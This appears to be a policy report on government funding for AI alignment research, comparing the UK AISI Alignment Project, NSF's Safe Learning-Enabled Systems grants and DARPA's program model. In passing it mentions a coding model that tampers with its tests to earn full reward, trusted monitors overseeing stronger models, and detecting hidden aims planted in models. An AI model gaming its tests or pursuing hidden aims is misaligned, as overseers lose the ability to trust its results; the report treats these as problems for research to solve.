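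AISI's alignment grants did not pay for training or for a full four-year doctorate. AISI advertised that it welcomed people who were only beginning to explore alignment, but it told career changers that it was less likely to approve them without evidence of relevant research. These rules make sense for a funder that wants results quickly, but they meant that AISI mostly paid people who could already do research. Expanding the program on the same terms would do little to train new researchers.

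### The second round

When AISI announced the 60 awards, it told researchers that the next round would open in the summer of 2026. By August, AISI had written on its website, without giving a reason, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer further academic grants.

The change most affects people who had planned on a second round. AISI had told unsuccessful applicants they could revise and resubmit their proposals, and some of the 41 shortlisted teams that did not win presumably had work ready to start. Researchers who moved into alignment expecting regular funding now have less reason to stay. A delay of about a year would do limited damage, and AISI still has the staff and procedures to reopen the competition. But its experience of choosing projects will become less useful if the people who ran the first round leave before the next one.

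### Money from AI companies

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), a fifth of the final fund. That is enough for about 12 projects at the average grant size. Microsoft also contributed, joining Anthropic and AWS. The computing credits from AWS may matter as much as grant money to some teams, since university researchers often cannot afford to run large experiments.

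OpenAI argues that outside researchers can pursue ideas that don't fit any one company's plans but might still matter if today's methods of building AI reach a dead end. This is a good argument for paying independent groups, though the sums are small for the companies. In *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, Quinn questions whether safety spending can keep pace with the industry's growth.

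The objection to taking the money is that AISI tests these companies' models. An institute that hopes for another donation may hesitate to publish an embarrassing result even if nobody pressures it, and so may a university team that hopes for another grant. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) also links the donations to questions about digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on.

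OpenAI says that its money did not create a new selection process or influence the existing one. That is believable for the first round, because reviewers had already assessed the proposals. Its grant also went through Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that helps administer it. In a later round, however, applicants would know from the start which companies were paying.

AISI's rules leave other funders some room for influence. Under the 2025 guidance, certain funders could add their own scoring to AISI's, and any limits on publication would depend on who paid for the project. AISI advised applicants to ask the funder about its requirements before releasing results. A company could use such terms to favor convenient topics or delay an unwelcome paper, though there is no public evidence that one has. AISI could prevent this by letting donors contribute only to a common fund and giving every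 team the same right to publish.

AISI could also do without the companies' cash. OpenAI's whole contribution was less than 5% of the additional £120 million that the government promised the institute in October 2026. Computing credits and access to unreleased models would be harder to replace, because only a few companies can supply them.

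## What did NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program show?

In October 2023, almost two years before AISI opened its alignment fund, NSF announced grants for AI safety research. The program, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES), had about $20 million for two rounds in 2023 and 2024. NSF ran the first round quickly and supported serious engineering research. But most of the projects that universities and NSF have described concern robots, vehicles and power systems, and only about a fifth concern general-purpose models such as chatbots.

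### From negotiation to the first grants

NSF had two private partners, Open Philanthropy and the foundation Good Ventures. The call for proposals followed "a year of negotiation", according to *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, a quarter of the planned total. NSF would pass the money on to researchers.

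NSF published the call for *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* on 27 February 2023. It expected to make about nine awards in each round: up to five "foundation" grants of at most $800,000 over three years, and up to four "synergy" grants of at most $1.5 million over four years. At their maximum sizes, these grants add up to exactly $10 million, so NSF evidently expected applicants to ask for as much as they could. Some did, including the University of New Hampshire, which later won $1,499,417, just $583 below the synergy limit.

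Applicants had to write a full proposal of up to 15 pages, without the short first stage that AISI used. A program officer then took advice, usually from three to ten outside experts, and made a recommendation to a division director. The two philanthropies could observe the process and read unsigned reviews, but NSF chose the projects. The philanthropies' employees could not join a proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. NSF therefore separated funders from project selection more cleanly than AISI, which let certain funders add their own scoring.

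NSF named four program officers from three divisions for SLES, a $10 million-a-year program. That is generous staffing compared with the one NASA official who handled $20.5 million, although the four presumably had other programs to run.

The first proposals were due on 26 May 2023, and NSF announced 11 awards worth $10.9 million on 31 October, about eight months after publishing the call (NSF, 2023). *NSF Selects Research Projects to Develop Secure AI Technologies* (Cooper, 2024), a trade-press article on the awards, is dated June 2024, but this date must belong to a later copy, since the Benton Institute listed NSF's announcement in its news digest on 1 November 2023.

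At least one grant started before the announcement. Arizona State University's *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems* gives 1 October, seven months after the call, as the start date of the university's $750,000 award.

If NSF had received one-year money on 1 March, it could therefore barely have signed its awards by 30 September. But like AISI, it started with its call already written, and it had only 11 awards to make. Including the year of negotiation, the first awards took about 20 months.

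The second round was slower. Proposals were due on 16 January 2024, and New Hampshire's grant is dated 30 August, more than seven months later. In the first round, Arizona State's grant started about four months after the deadline.

### What NSF asked for

A learning-enabled system is any system with machine-learning parts, such as a self-driving car or a chatbot. Developers usually test such systems on a fixed set of examples and report their accuracy. NSF wanted stronger evidence, so it asked researchers to show that a system would stay safe in rare and extreme conditions, and to develop ways of monitoring it for unsafe behavior after release. NSF also invited work on inspecting a model's internal logic to find problems that tests of its behavior would miss.

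Alignment research was clearly eligible for the program. One of the failures NSF wanted to prevent was a system "competently achieving unintended objectives", which would include a coding model that learns to tamper with its tests.

NSF also excluded research on defenses against deliberate attacks, which ruled out many studies of how users get around a chatbot's safeguards. Nor would it fund projects that made systems safer mainly by improving ordinary measures of performance, such as accuracy. This second exclusion sensibly guarded against applicants who wanted to describe any improvement to a model as safety research.

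The rules for proposals probably did more to shape the program. Each team had to say in plain English what safety meant for its system, list the conditions under which the system would be safe, and explain how it would show that the system was safe under those conditions. NSF accepted experimental evidence as well as mathematical proof, but it required a precise definition of safety. Teams seeking the larger grants also had to run experiments on an actual system.

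These demands are much easier to meet with a robot than with a chatbot. Researchers discussed the problem in February 2025 at a Philadelphia meeting of SLES grant holders and guests, organized by Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a drone that must not hit the ceiling. An engineer can write that rule as a limit on the drone's height and check whether the drone could ever exceed it. Nobody has a comparable formula for "the model does not mislead its user". The participants noted that formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system obeys a written rule, often can't handle properties that depend on meaning.

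### Fourteen projects

In its announcement, NSF summarized the 11 projects of the first round. Universities have described at least three projects from the second. Adams (2024), in *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models*, describes one on large language models. The University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place* describes one on home robots, and Georgia Tech's *AE Professor’s Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence* describes one on control. NSF had planned about nine awards in that round, so this count probably omits several.

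The table lists a project under general-purpose models if its title or summary is about generative AI, language models or programs that generate sequences such as text. It lists any other project under formal verification if the project's main product is a way to check a system against a written specification. The control and robotics group contains the remaining projects on machines, infrastructure and systems that learn to act in an environment.

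| Subject | Universities | Round | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks and fail-safes for generative AI | Harvard | 1 | General-purpose models |
| Enforcing safety limits on programs that generate sequences | UCLA, Illinois | 1 | General-purpose models |
| Detecting errors and inconsistency in large language models | Illinois | 2 | General-purpose models |
| A monitor that intervenes when a robot acts unsafely | Princeton | 1 | Control and robotics |
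| Power systems in rare or unexpected conditions | Virginia Tech, UC Berkeley | 1 | Control and robotics |
| Learning by trial and error while limiting rare disasters | Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | 1 | Control and robotics |
| Learning by trial and error with mathematical guarantees | Pennsylvania | 1 | Control and robotics |
| Autonomous systems that adapt to unexpected changes | Illinois, South Carolina | 1 | Control and robotics |
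| Balancing safety and learning in unknown environments | Pennsylvania, UC Berkeley | 1 | Control and robotics |
| Stress tests for self-driving software | Virginia | 1 | Control and robotics |
| Robots that help older people live at home | New Hampshire | 2 | Control and robotics |
| Combining two kinds of learning in autonomous machines | Georgia Tech | 2 | Control and robotics |
| Safety assessment of autonomous systems | Nebraska–Lincoln, Augusta | 1 | Formal verification |
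| Recognizing data unlike the training data | Wisconsin–Madison | 1 | Other machine learning |

Nine of the 14 projects fall under control and robotics and three under general-purpose models. A few could arguably be classified differently, since the UCLA and Illinois project also involves verification and several of the robotics teams use formal methods, but moving two or three would not change the overall picture. The investigators' backgrounds confirm it. According to the workshop report, most SLES investigators came from control theory, formal methods or research on cyber-physical systems (machines under computer control).

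The timing may explain some of this. Researchers wrote the first-round proposals about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many engineers had not yet begun to work on such models. The second round's three awards are too few to show whether interest had shifted by then.

### Safe robots and aligned models

Most of the robotics projects take the system's goal as given and try to prevent dangerous failures, such as a car crash. This is alignment in the broad sense of making AI do what people intend, but alignment researchers worry more about a capable system that succeeds at the wrong goal.

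The project by Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State shows the difference. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each result, and learns to choose actions that earn more. Ordinary methods estimate only the average reward. Suppose one robot earns 10 points on every run, while another earns 12 points on 99 runs out of 100 and loses 188 on the last because it crashes. Both average 10 points:

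0.99 × 12 − 0.01 × 188 = 10.

Two robots can earn the same average reward even if one of them sometimes crashes, so a method that looks only at averages can't tell them apart. In *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Systems*, Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead estimate how likely each level of reward is, so designers can reject the robot that sometimes crashes. They also try to keep robots safe while they are still learning.

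This is useful if the reward measures what people want. It would not expose the coding model that tampers with its tests, because that model would get the maximum reward every time.

Even the Illinois project on language models is only partly about alignment. Han Zhao and Tong Zhang plan to use their $800,000 to measure a model's inconsistency and false statements automatically, so that people need not label its answers one by one. They are using optimal transport, a mathematical theory that can be used to measure how far apart two distributions are. One part covers unfamiliar situations and rare events, another covers consistency between answers to similar questions, and a third is meant to keep the model's answers in line with the user's aims. A model that misled its users in the same way every time could pass the consistency test, so the researchers would have to detect the problem in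 the third part.

Some ideas from robotics could still carry over to alignment research. The Illinois and South Carolina team calls its design "Data-enabled Simplex", after an older method in control engineering in which a simple, trusted controller takes over when a complicated one behaves badly. Alignment researchers working on AI control similarly use a weaker but trusted model to monitor a stronger one. Knowing when to intervene is difficult, because a monitor may have no independent way to check a chatbot's answer, whereas a robot's sensors can measure its distance from a wall. The workshop participants noted more generally that a monitor often lacks the correct answer while a system is running.

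### Were these projects relabelled?

If researchers merely relabelled work they would have done anyway, the government got little new research for its money. But a funder should welcome researchers who move into the field by applying familiar methods to problems that are new to them.

Project descriptions are a poor guide because applicants write them to suit the funder. The Georgia Tech project's abstract, in CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, says that testing a system on fixed examples "provides only limited assurance when exposed to unprecedented conditions". NSF's call contains the same words, and several nearby phrases match closely. Applicants often echo a call to show that their work is relevant, so the overlap doesn't prove relabelling, but a reviewer has to look past the opening paragraph.

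A better test is to compare the project with the team's earlier work on three points: the kind of system, the method, and the failure the team wants to prevent. If all three are the same, the money probably continued an existing line of research. If the system or the failure is new, the money may have drawn the team into safety research. It also helps to know whether another funder was ready to pay for the project.

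Most of the public evidence suggests that SLES funded researchers to continue existing lines of work. According to Tucker, Naira Hovakimyan of Illinois is leading the "Simplex" project with a computer science colleague and a former postdoc from her lab. Researchers on both of the University of Pennsylvania's first-round projects belong to its GRASP Lab, a robotics center. NSF has also supported very similar research through its program on cyber-physical systems, including a project described in CPS-VO's *Safe Learning-Enabled Cyberphysical Systems*. At least some SLES teams could therefore have applied for funding elsewhere in NSF.

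There is little sign that researchers relabelled their work to mislead NSF. Control engineers were proving that machines would stay within safe limits long before anyone offered them money for AI safety, and NSF asked for that kind of work. But a legislature worried about advanced AI could see "safe learning-enabled systems" in a budget and wrongly assume that the money funded research on the models it was worried about.

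Background and past collaborators are only rough evidence. A better study could count how many of each winner's papers dealt with the same system and failure, both in the five years before the call and among the papers the grant supported. Applicants who narrowly missed an award would make a good comparison group. If they published similar work anyway, NSF's money made little difference. NSF has the names and review scores needed for this comparison, but it treats reviews as confidential, so it would have to do the study itself or give researchers protected access.

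### What followed the two rounds

It is early to judge the research, because three-year projects from the first round were due to end around the autumn of 2026 and four-year projects from the second could run until 2028. By 2025, Ying and colleagues had presented results at a workshop on safe reinforcement learning, and other grant holders had presented theirs in talks and posters in Philadelphia. The projects were therefore active, but there is little evidence here of whether anyone outside the teams is using the results.

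NSF requires less contact with its teams than AISI does. NSF investigators submit an annual report to a program officer and attend an annual meeting, whereas most AISI teams have a monthly call. Light supervision lets professors follow unexpected results, but it is less suitable when the technology changes during a project. At the Philadelphia workshop, participants asked how to protect AI agents and models that reason through long problems, which few people had in mind when the first proposals were due.

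There is no clear sign that NSF ended any of the awards early. Arizona State's record still listed its grant as active in 2026, with an end date of 30 September 2027. FindGrants, a commercial database, lists an NSF award of up to $400,000 with a description that matches the Nebraska–Lincoln and Augusta project. The award number begins with 26, which suggests that NSF issued it in fiscal year 2026, perhaps because an investigator moved to another university. Universities rarely announce canceled grants, so the lack of reported cancellations is weak evidence that the other projects kept their funding.

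NSF planned only two rounds of the program. It has since archived the program's page, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, which names no successor. After an October 2023 executive order on AI, NSF announced another initiative that offers planning grants for "test beds" where researchers can study AI in secure, realistic settings. Shared facilities like these could help safety researchers, but they don't replace grants for the research itself.

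Participants in the Philadelphia workshop wanted a new program that would bring engineers together with specialists in language models, machine-learning theory and how people use AI. They argued that companies neglect safety because it is hard to make money from it. This argument is less convincing for some projects than for others, since a maker of self-driving cars has obvious commercial reasons to prevent crashes. Many participants would also be natural applicants for the program they recommended.

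### Should a safety call be broad?

One argument for a broad call is that it reached established professors, who have laboratories and students and can start work soon after a grant arrives. NSF's reputation helps to attract them. Hovakimyan described her award as "very prestigious". Zhao and Zhang said that they would apply for further support when their grant ended, and planned to use its results in two existing courses and a new graduate course. A small award may therefore bring more people into the field than it pays for.

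Michael Littman, who directed one of the NSF divisions behind the program, said that NSF had received "what appear to be some really fantastic proposals", according to the Potomac Officers Club's *NSF Pursuing AI-Based Safe Learning-Enabled Systems Research*. He was not a neutral judge, and a "fantastic" proposal could be about robot control rather than alignment. Without the number of applications and their scores, we can learn little from his comment about how many more projects deserved money.

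The argument against breadth is that it can leave little money for research on general-purpose models. If the two first-round projects on such models were of average size, they received about $2 million, or 18% of the total. The managers of a $100 million program with the same mix could truthfully report spending all of it on AI safety, but only about $18 million would go to projects on general-purpose models, and only part of that would pay for alignment research.

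Open Philanthropy gave the program $5 million as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. If the second round had the same mix as the first, the whole program spent a little under $4 million on general-purpose models. Open Philanthropy might have supported more of this work by funding it directly. But its grant may also have helped persuade NSF to treat AI safety as a respectable subject, which a direct grant to a few professors would not have done.

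AISI's later call for proposals weakens the argument that a call has to be broad to attract outsiders. It asked specifically for alignment research and still attracted economists and physicists. AISI had some advantages over NSF, since interest in AI had grown by 2025, applicants could come from almost anywhere, and most had to write only a short proposal. But AISI also defined the problem narrowly without restricting who could work on it. NSF had left the problem open, but it required a kind of evidence that control engineers were best prepared to supply.

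NSF could change this without altering its review process. It could reserve most of the money for projects on general-purpose models and ask every applicant which unintended goal or hidden behavior their work would prevent or reveal. It could also recruit reviewers who have studied such failures. An engineer with a new idea for monitoring a language model could still compete, while a proposal for a safer drone would go to one of NSF's existing programs.

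## Could NSF run a much larger program today?

NSF could probably run a $100 million competition for alignment research in about a year, even though it has lost about a third of its staff. In October 2026 it announced more than $110 million for 49 teams working on wireless networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSF Picks 49 Teams for $110M VINES NextG Wireless Program*. Keeping the money on alignment and supervising the projects would be harder, because both need program officers who know the subject.

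NSF's mandate is broad enough to cover alignment research. Congress created the agency in 1950 to "promote the progress of science", which includes research into why AI models pursue unintended goals. NSF has already funded AI safety research through its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) program.

NSF also has close ties with universities. It provides about a quarter of federal support for their basic research, according to Scientific American. In fiscal year 2024 it was the largest federal funder of university research in computer and information science, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). So many professors who might move into alignment have applied to NSF before, and their universities know its rules. CAISI would have to build those relationships from scratch.

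### How a program officer chooses projects

NSF has hundreds of program officers, all experts in their fields and some of them professors on temporary leave, according to Science (2025). A program officer finds outside reviewers for proposals and often brings them together as a panel to compare a batch. The program officer then recommends the strongest proposals, and a more senior official has to agree before the grants office issues an award. Once a project starts, the program officer reads its annual reports.

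The reviewers' advice therefore depends on whom the program officer invites. An officer who doesn't know the alignment field might fill a panel with control engineers, who would favor the kind of robotics projects that dominated SLES.

NSF recently changed how it reviews proposals. Granted AI, a commercial site for grant applicants, reports that since December 2025 a proposal has needed only two reviews instead of three, that NSF staff may write one of them, and that panels are optional. Physics Today (2026) confirms the change but not these details. If these details are correct, a competition with 1,000 proposals could need as few as 1,000 outside reviews instead of 3,000. That would ease the shortage of independent reviewers, but NSF staff would have more to read and fewer outsiders could question a program officer's judgment.

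NSF took between four and seven and a half months after the proposal deadline to decide three recent competitions. The first SLES round was the fastest and the second the slowest. The third competition was to choose a team to run a shared AI research facility. NSF published the call, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), on 2 September 2025. Proposals were due on 4 February 2026, and NSF announced the winner on 1 September 2026, a year after the call. This competition produced one large award, so its timing may not be typical of ordinary grants.

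At that pace, NSF could not commit one-year money that arrived in March. But money in its main research account is normally available for two years, and Congress has given it emergency money on the same terms. NSF received $76 million in two-year funds for its coronavirus response in 2020 and another $600 million in 2021, according to its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). If Congress enacted similar funding for alignment research on 1 March, NSF would have 19 months to make its awards.

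NSF can move faster with small grants. When a wildfire threatened the Grand Canyon's only water source in 2025, NSF used rapid-response money to help a university team monitor the spring. It could use the same kind of funding to pay researchers to study an AI incident while a larger competition was under way.

### A smaller staff with nearly the same research budget

Congress has protected NSF's research budget so far. The White House asked for $3.9 billion for fiscal year 2026, but Congress "soundly rejected" the cut and provided $8.75 billion, according to AIP. The request for 2027 is almost as low. It is a better guide to what the White House wants than to what NSF will get, especially now that Democrats have won both houses.

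| | Fiscal year 2025 (plan) | Fiscal year 2027 (request) |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget, excluding mandatory funds | $8.83 billion | $3.96 billion |
| Computing directorate | $933 million | $346 million |
| Proposals for research grants | 32,200 | 31,100 |
| Research grants awarded | 5,800 | 2,100 |
| Success rate for research grants | 18% | 7% |
| Average research grant per year | $192,400 | $218,800 |
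| Total workforce (full-time equivalents) | 1,870 | 1,458 |
| Staff on loan from universities and other employers | 287 | 150 |

Congress kept NSF's main research account at $7.18 billion in 2026, the same as in 2025, but cut the account that pays for operations and the staff who manage the research from $448 million to $355 million. Part of this cut is an accounting change, since NSF moved its information technology costs into the research account.

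By February 2026 NSF had about 1,300 people on its payroll. Its chief management officer, Micah Cheatham, told the agency's governing board that this was "too low". Eos' *After restructuring NSF wants to hire more staff but reduce solicitations* (2026) reports that he was seeking approval to hire. *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review* (Cobb, 2026) puts the total at 65% of what it had been a year earlier, so NSF must have had about 2,000 people in February 2025. Eos reports a loss of only 18.3% between September 2024 and October 2025, perhaps because the two counts cover different groups of workers.

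Most of those who left did so voluntarily, after the government offered them administrative leave if they agreed to resign or retire. But NSF had already fired probationary employees in February 2025, many of them program officers, according to Texas Public Radio (2025). There is no good public count of the program officers who remain. Proposals per employee are a rough measure of the strain. NSF expected about 38,700 competitive proposals in fiscal year 2025, or 19 for each of 2,000 employees. With 1,300 employees, that would rise to 30 each.

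NSF also planned to cut its temporary staff from 368 to 70, according to E&E News' *NSF initiates more layoffs amid major agency shake-up*. Most are "rotators", scientists who work at NSF for a few years while remaining employed by a university or another organization. Losing them could hurt an alignment program disproportionately, because borrowing a professor for two years is the easiest way for NSF to bring in knowledge of a new field. The agency now seems to have retreated from the deepest cut, since its request for 2027 includes 150 rotators, with AI among the subjects they would work on.

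To reduce the workload, NSF wants to cut its funding calls from more than 200 to 100 or fewer. According to NSF, the 12 broad calls it published in August 2026 are worth over $1.5 billion and offer both long awards and quick, short-term grants. Fewer calls should save work for applicants as well as staff. But a broad call on computing would probably attract few alignment proposals, and those would have to compete with proposals from every other area of computer science. Congress would need to tell NSF to run a separate alignment competition, or at least to set money aside for one.

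### Fewer checks on awards, and more political ones

In 2025 NSF abolished the divisions that grouped its programs. The division directors' main job was to approve program officers' recommendations, according to a former employee quoted by Science. NSF said it wanted fewer senior executives and planned to cut their posts from 143 to 59. Cheatham said most employees now have three layers of management above them instead of five. That could speed up decisions, but fewer experienced people are available to question a weak choice, a weakness that NASA's asteroid program also had.

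On 25 April 2026, President Trump dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which sets NSF's policies and approves its largest awards. According to the House Science Committee, every seat was still empty in early July. The vacancies would not delay ordinary alignment grants, but they might prevent NSF from getting approval for a very large alignment center.

Political appointees have gained more say over individual grants. An executive order of August 2025 requires a senior appointee to review discretionary awards. Earlier that year, NSF ended almost 1,400 grants, worth more than $1 billion, within three weeks, as Science reported. By July the total had reached 1,600, according to employees quoted by Government Executive (2025).

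FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* describes how officials chose some of the grants to terminate. In May 2025 a member of the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting team, wrote that the White House had just sent him a list of grants on misinformation to terminate. In July 2026 Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress that the White House was "not involved in which proposals get funding" at NSF. A spokesperson later said that Kratsios was speaking only for his own office.

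Alignment projects may be less likely than most to lose their grants, because the administration treats AI as a priority. Still, a professor who has seen colleagues lose grants halfway through a project may hesitate to hire a doctoral student for four years. At NSF, as at CAISI, political appointees could also discourage research that might embarrass a prominent company.

### Paying for several years at once

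The White House has also pressed agencies to pay for whole multi-year awards up front. The clearest case is NIH, which plans to do this for all its research project grants in 2027, although Congress has opposed overuse of the practice and limited it, according to FABBS's *President’s FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026).

The choice would make a large difference to an alignment fund. Suppose NSF gives three-year awards of $600,000. With $100 million, it can pay for about 167 in full. If it pays $200,000 a year instead, it can start 500 projects, but it will need another $200 million over the next two years to finish them. Paying in full is therefore much safer when Congress provides the money only once. However, a program officer who has already committed all the money can't pressure a failing team by withholding the next instalment.

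### What NSF spends on AI

NSF (2026) put its AI spending at $965 million for fiscal year 2025 and requested $655 million for 2027. The 2025 figure is larger than the budget of its computing directorate, so it must include a lot of work elsewhere in the agency. It covers education, computing facilities, and the use of AI in fields such as farming and medicine, and NSF warns that it may overlap with other totals.

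These figures don't show how much NSF spends on alignment. The request includes "interpretability, control and robustness" in a long list of research subjects, along with computer vision and robotics, but gives no separate amount for them. As a rough comparison, the SLES budget of about $10 million a year equaled about 1% of NSF's AI spending in 2025, and little of the SLES money went to projects on general-purpose models.

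NSF's largest AI research projects also focus mainly on topics other than alignment. Since 2019 it has funded National AI Research Institutes, in which universities, companies and public agencies work together on a theme. Its new investments in 2027 would go to AI for scientific discovery and to the overlap between AI and quantum computing. The institutes could be a model for a large alignment center, but NSF would need to choose a new theme and find a team able to lead the center.

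The National AI Research Resource could help sooner. It gives researchers access to computing power, data and AI models from public and private providers. NSF says the pilot has supported over 800 projects since 2024. In September 2026 NSF announced a permanent operations center for it, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The two will run a single website for applicants, train users and coordinate the providers.

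*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) gives the center's budget as $35 million over five years and lists "AI interpretability, security and trust" among the goals of the wider resource. The award, $7 million a year, mainly pays for running the service, and researchers will still depend on what the providers contribute. An alignment fund could buy more computing time through the service without setting up a new system.

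### Could NSF fund proposals it now declines?

In 2021 NSF's director told Congress that the agency was "only funding 50 percent" of what it could have supported. If that were still true, NSF would have turned down one good proposal for each of the 5,800 research grants it expected to make in fiscal year 2025. An average grant is $192,400 a year for three years, or about $577,000, so funding the rejected proposals would have cost about $3.3 billion. The director had an interest in showing that NSF needed more money, but even half that amount would be far more than an alignment fund could use.

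Very few of these proposals are likely to be about alignment, though. If one in a hundred were, NSF would have 58 good alignment proposals worth about $33 million, which it could fund within months, much as it funded waiting proposals in the 2009 stimulus. To spend $100 million on proposals from the same group, it would have to include projects on other subjects. Nobody has published the actual share, but NSF could estimate it by having a few alignment researchers read a sample of recently declined AI proposals under its usual confidentiality rules.

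A deep cut to the rest of NSF would make this harder to judge. If the agency made only 2,100 research grants in 2027, thousands of computer scientists, engineers and mathematicians would be looking for money, and a well-funded alignment call would attract many of them. Some would be excellent recruits, but others would relabel projects that had just failed to get funding, and overworked program officers would have to tell the two groups apart.

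### Who would supervise the grants?

There is less evidence that the staff losses would make a new program slow. The competition for the AI resource's operations center went from deadline to announcement slightly faster than the second SLES round did before the cuts. The $110 million wireless competition shows that NSF can still finish a program of the right size. But both competitions were on subjects the administration supports, in fields where NSF has known the experts for years, so they probably show the agency at its best.

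Supervision is a more serious concern, although NSF, like CAISI, would need only about ten program officers for a $100 million fund. NSF spent roughly $234,000 on pay and benefits per regular employee in 2025, so ten officers would cost about $2.3 million a year.

NSF's difficulty is getting permission to hire the right people. It pays its regular employees from its operations account, so a larger research account does not automatically pay for more regular staff, and Congress limits how much the agency can transfer between the two. In the 2020 coronavirus act, Congress put $75 million into research and only $1 million into operations.

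NSF pays its rotators from the research account, however, so it could use a small part of a new alignment fund to borrow specialists from universities even if Congress added no money for salaries. But the administration has been cutting these posts, and NSF has moved rotators out of senior management because they cannot evaluate federal employees' performance, according to AIP. An alignment program would also need a permanent employee in charge, preferably one who stayed until the first grants finished.

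## Could DARPA's program managers start alignment programs quickly?

NSF supplements its permanent staff with experts on temporary loan, whose posts the administration has been cutting. DARPA relies on temporary experts to run its research, and these program managers typically serve less than five years, according to DARPA's *Program Managers*. With a suitable manager, DARPA could probably open an alignment program within a year, and it could easily absorb $100 million. It would have more trouble keeping the work from shifting toward the reliability of military systems and finding tests of progress that a misaligned model couldn't pass.

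DARPA's budget is $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026, and the White House requested $5.039 billion for 2027. The increase alone would be about seven times a $100 million alignment fund. In 2016 DARPA had about 220 government employees, including nearly 100 program managers, who oversaw about 250 programs. If those numbers are still roughly right, each manager is responsible for about $43 million a year, and an average program costs about $17 million a year. Spread over four years, $100 million would pay for one or two average programs, which a single manager could run.

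CAISI or NSF would need about ten program managers to manage the same sum. DARPA needs fewer because it makes larger awards and gives its managers support teams, but this means one or two people would decide what the whole fund was for.

### From an idea to a program

A DARPA program manager starts with a problem and looks for people who might solve it, whereas an NSF program officer mostly chooses among ideas that professors send in. The DARPA manager may first pay for a small preliminary study, called a seedling. The manager then has to justify a full program by answering a set of questions named after George Heilmeier, who directed the agency in the 1970s. The table applies these questions to an imaginary program on finding hidden aims in AI models.

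| Heilmeier's question, in brief | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do? | Tell whether a model pursues an aim that its developer did not intend |
| How do people do it today, and with what limits? | Specialists question the model and examine its internal computations, which is slow and may miss things |
| What is new, and why might it work? | Automated tools could search many more of the model's internal computations |
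| Who cares? | Developers, and agencies deciding whether to use a model |
| What are the risks? | The tools may find only the kinds of aims that researchers thought to plant |
| What will it cost, and how long will it take? | $60 million over four years |
| What are the midterm and final exams? | Find planted aims in models that the teams have never seen |

The manager presents the case to the head of a technical office and then to DARPA's director. If the director approves it, the manager publishes a call for proposals, and government reviewers assess them. Most programs run in phases, with targets for each. When a phase ends, the manager can continue a project, change it or stop it.

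DARPA accepts that some programs will fail. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2020) describes a hypersonic aircraft that lost large parts of its outer shell and exploded nine minutes into a planned 30-minute flight in 2011. The program ended that year. In 2020 DARPA closed a rocket-launching competition without naming a winner. These failures were obvious, which made it easier to stop funding the work.

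DARPA's system concentrates judgment in one manager, much as NASA's asteroid program did, though a DARPA manager has to persuade two superiors before starting. A manager with a good idea can act without winning over a panel of rivals, but one with a mistaken theory of alignment could spend the whole fund on it. DARPA could limit that risk by splitting the money among three managers with different views, at about $33 million each.

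### Special powers over hiring and contracts

Congress has given DARPA flexible powers to hire people and make agreements. These powers helped it work with people and organizations that might otherwise have avoided the Defense Department, according to a later edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*. DARPA can appoint technical experts without the usual civil service competition, pay them more than the ordinary federal scale allows, and borrow people from universities.

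One former manager says in *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies* that they started work three weeks after interviewing with the director, but the whole process took longer because a DARPA office had already vetted them intensively. DARPA has to replace about a fifth of its managers each year, or about 20 people if it still has 100, so it could look for one or two alignment specialists as part of its normal recruiting. It would still have to compete with AI companies' salaries. The Defense Department hired about 59,500 fewer civilians in 2025 than in recent years because of a hiring freeze, according to GAO, but that figure doesn't show whether DARPA lost any managers.

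DARPA can also use agreements called "other transactions", which let DARPA and the recipient negotiate who owns the results, what records the recipient keeps and which milestones trigger a payment. A small research group can therefore take the money without first setting up the accounting system that some federal contracts require. This shortens the last step before an award, but it doesn't speed up designing a good program or reading proposals.

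At an event on AI and biotechnology in Washington on 5 and 6 December 2024, DARPA showed how short that last step can be. It heard from 77 presenters, chosen from short white papers, and awarded 42 projects using agreements that the parties could sign the same day. Of the 42 winners, 29 had never worked for DARPA. The full process took longer than two days, since officials must have read the white papers and prepared the terms in advance. Still, the format would suit alignment, where many good researchers have never worked with the Pentagon.

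DARPA could fund some alignment research without starting a new program. Its Defense Sciences Office has published a general call for ideas that its existing programs don't cover, and DARPA encourages researchers to speak to a program manager before applying. The call excludes research that mainly produces "evolutionary improvements to the existing state of practice". That would rule out some useful alignment work, such as repeating another team's experiment on a newer model.

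### Earlier programs on reliable machines

DARPA has spent heavily on AI that people can trust. It invested more than $2 billion through its AI Next campaign, which began in 2018, and later started AI Forward, an initiative focused on trustworthiness, according to DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*. Most of this work wasn't alignment research, but a few programs came close.

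DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, announced in 2017, dealt with vehicles and other machines with learned components. Its researchers developed ways to check these machines before use and monitor them during use. In one demonstration, a neural network steered an aircraft along a taxiway while separate monitors kept the aircraft safe even when the network had defects. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program later funded similar work.

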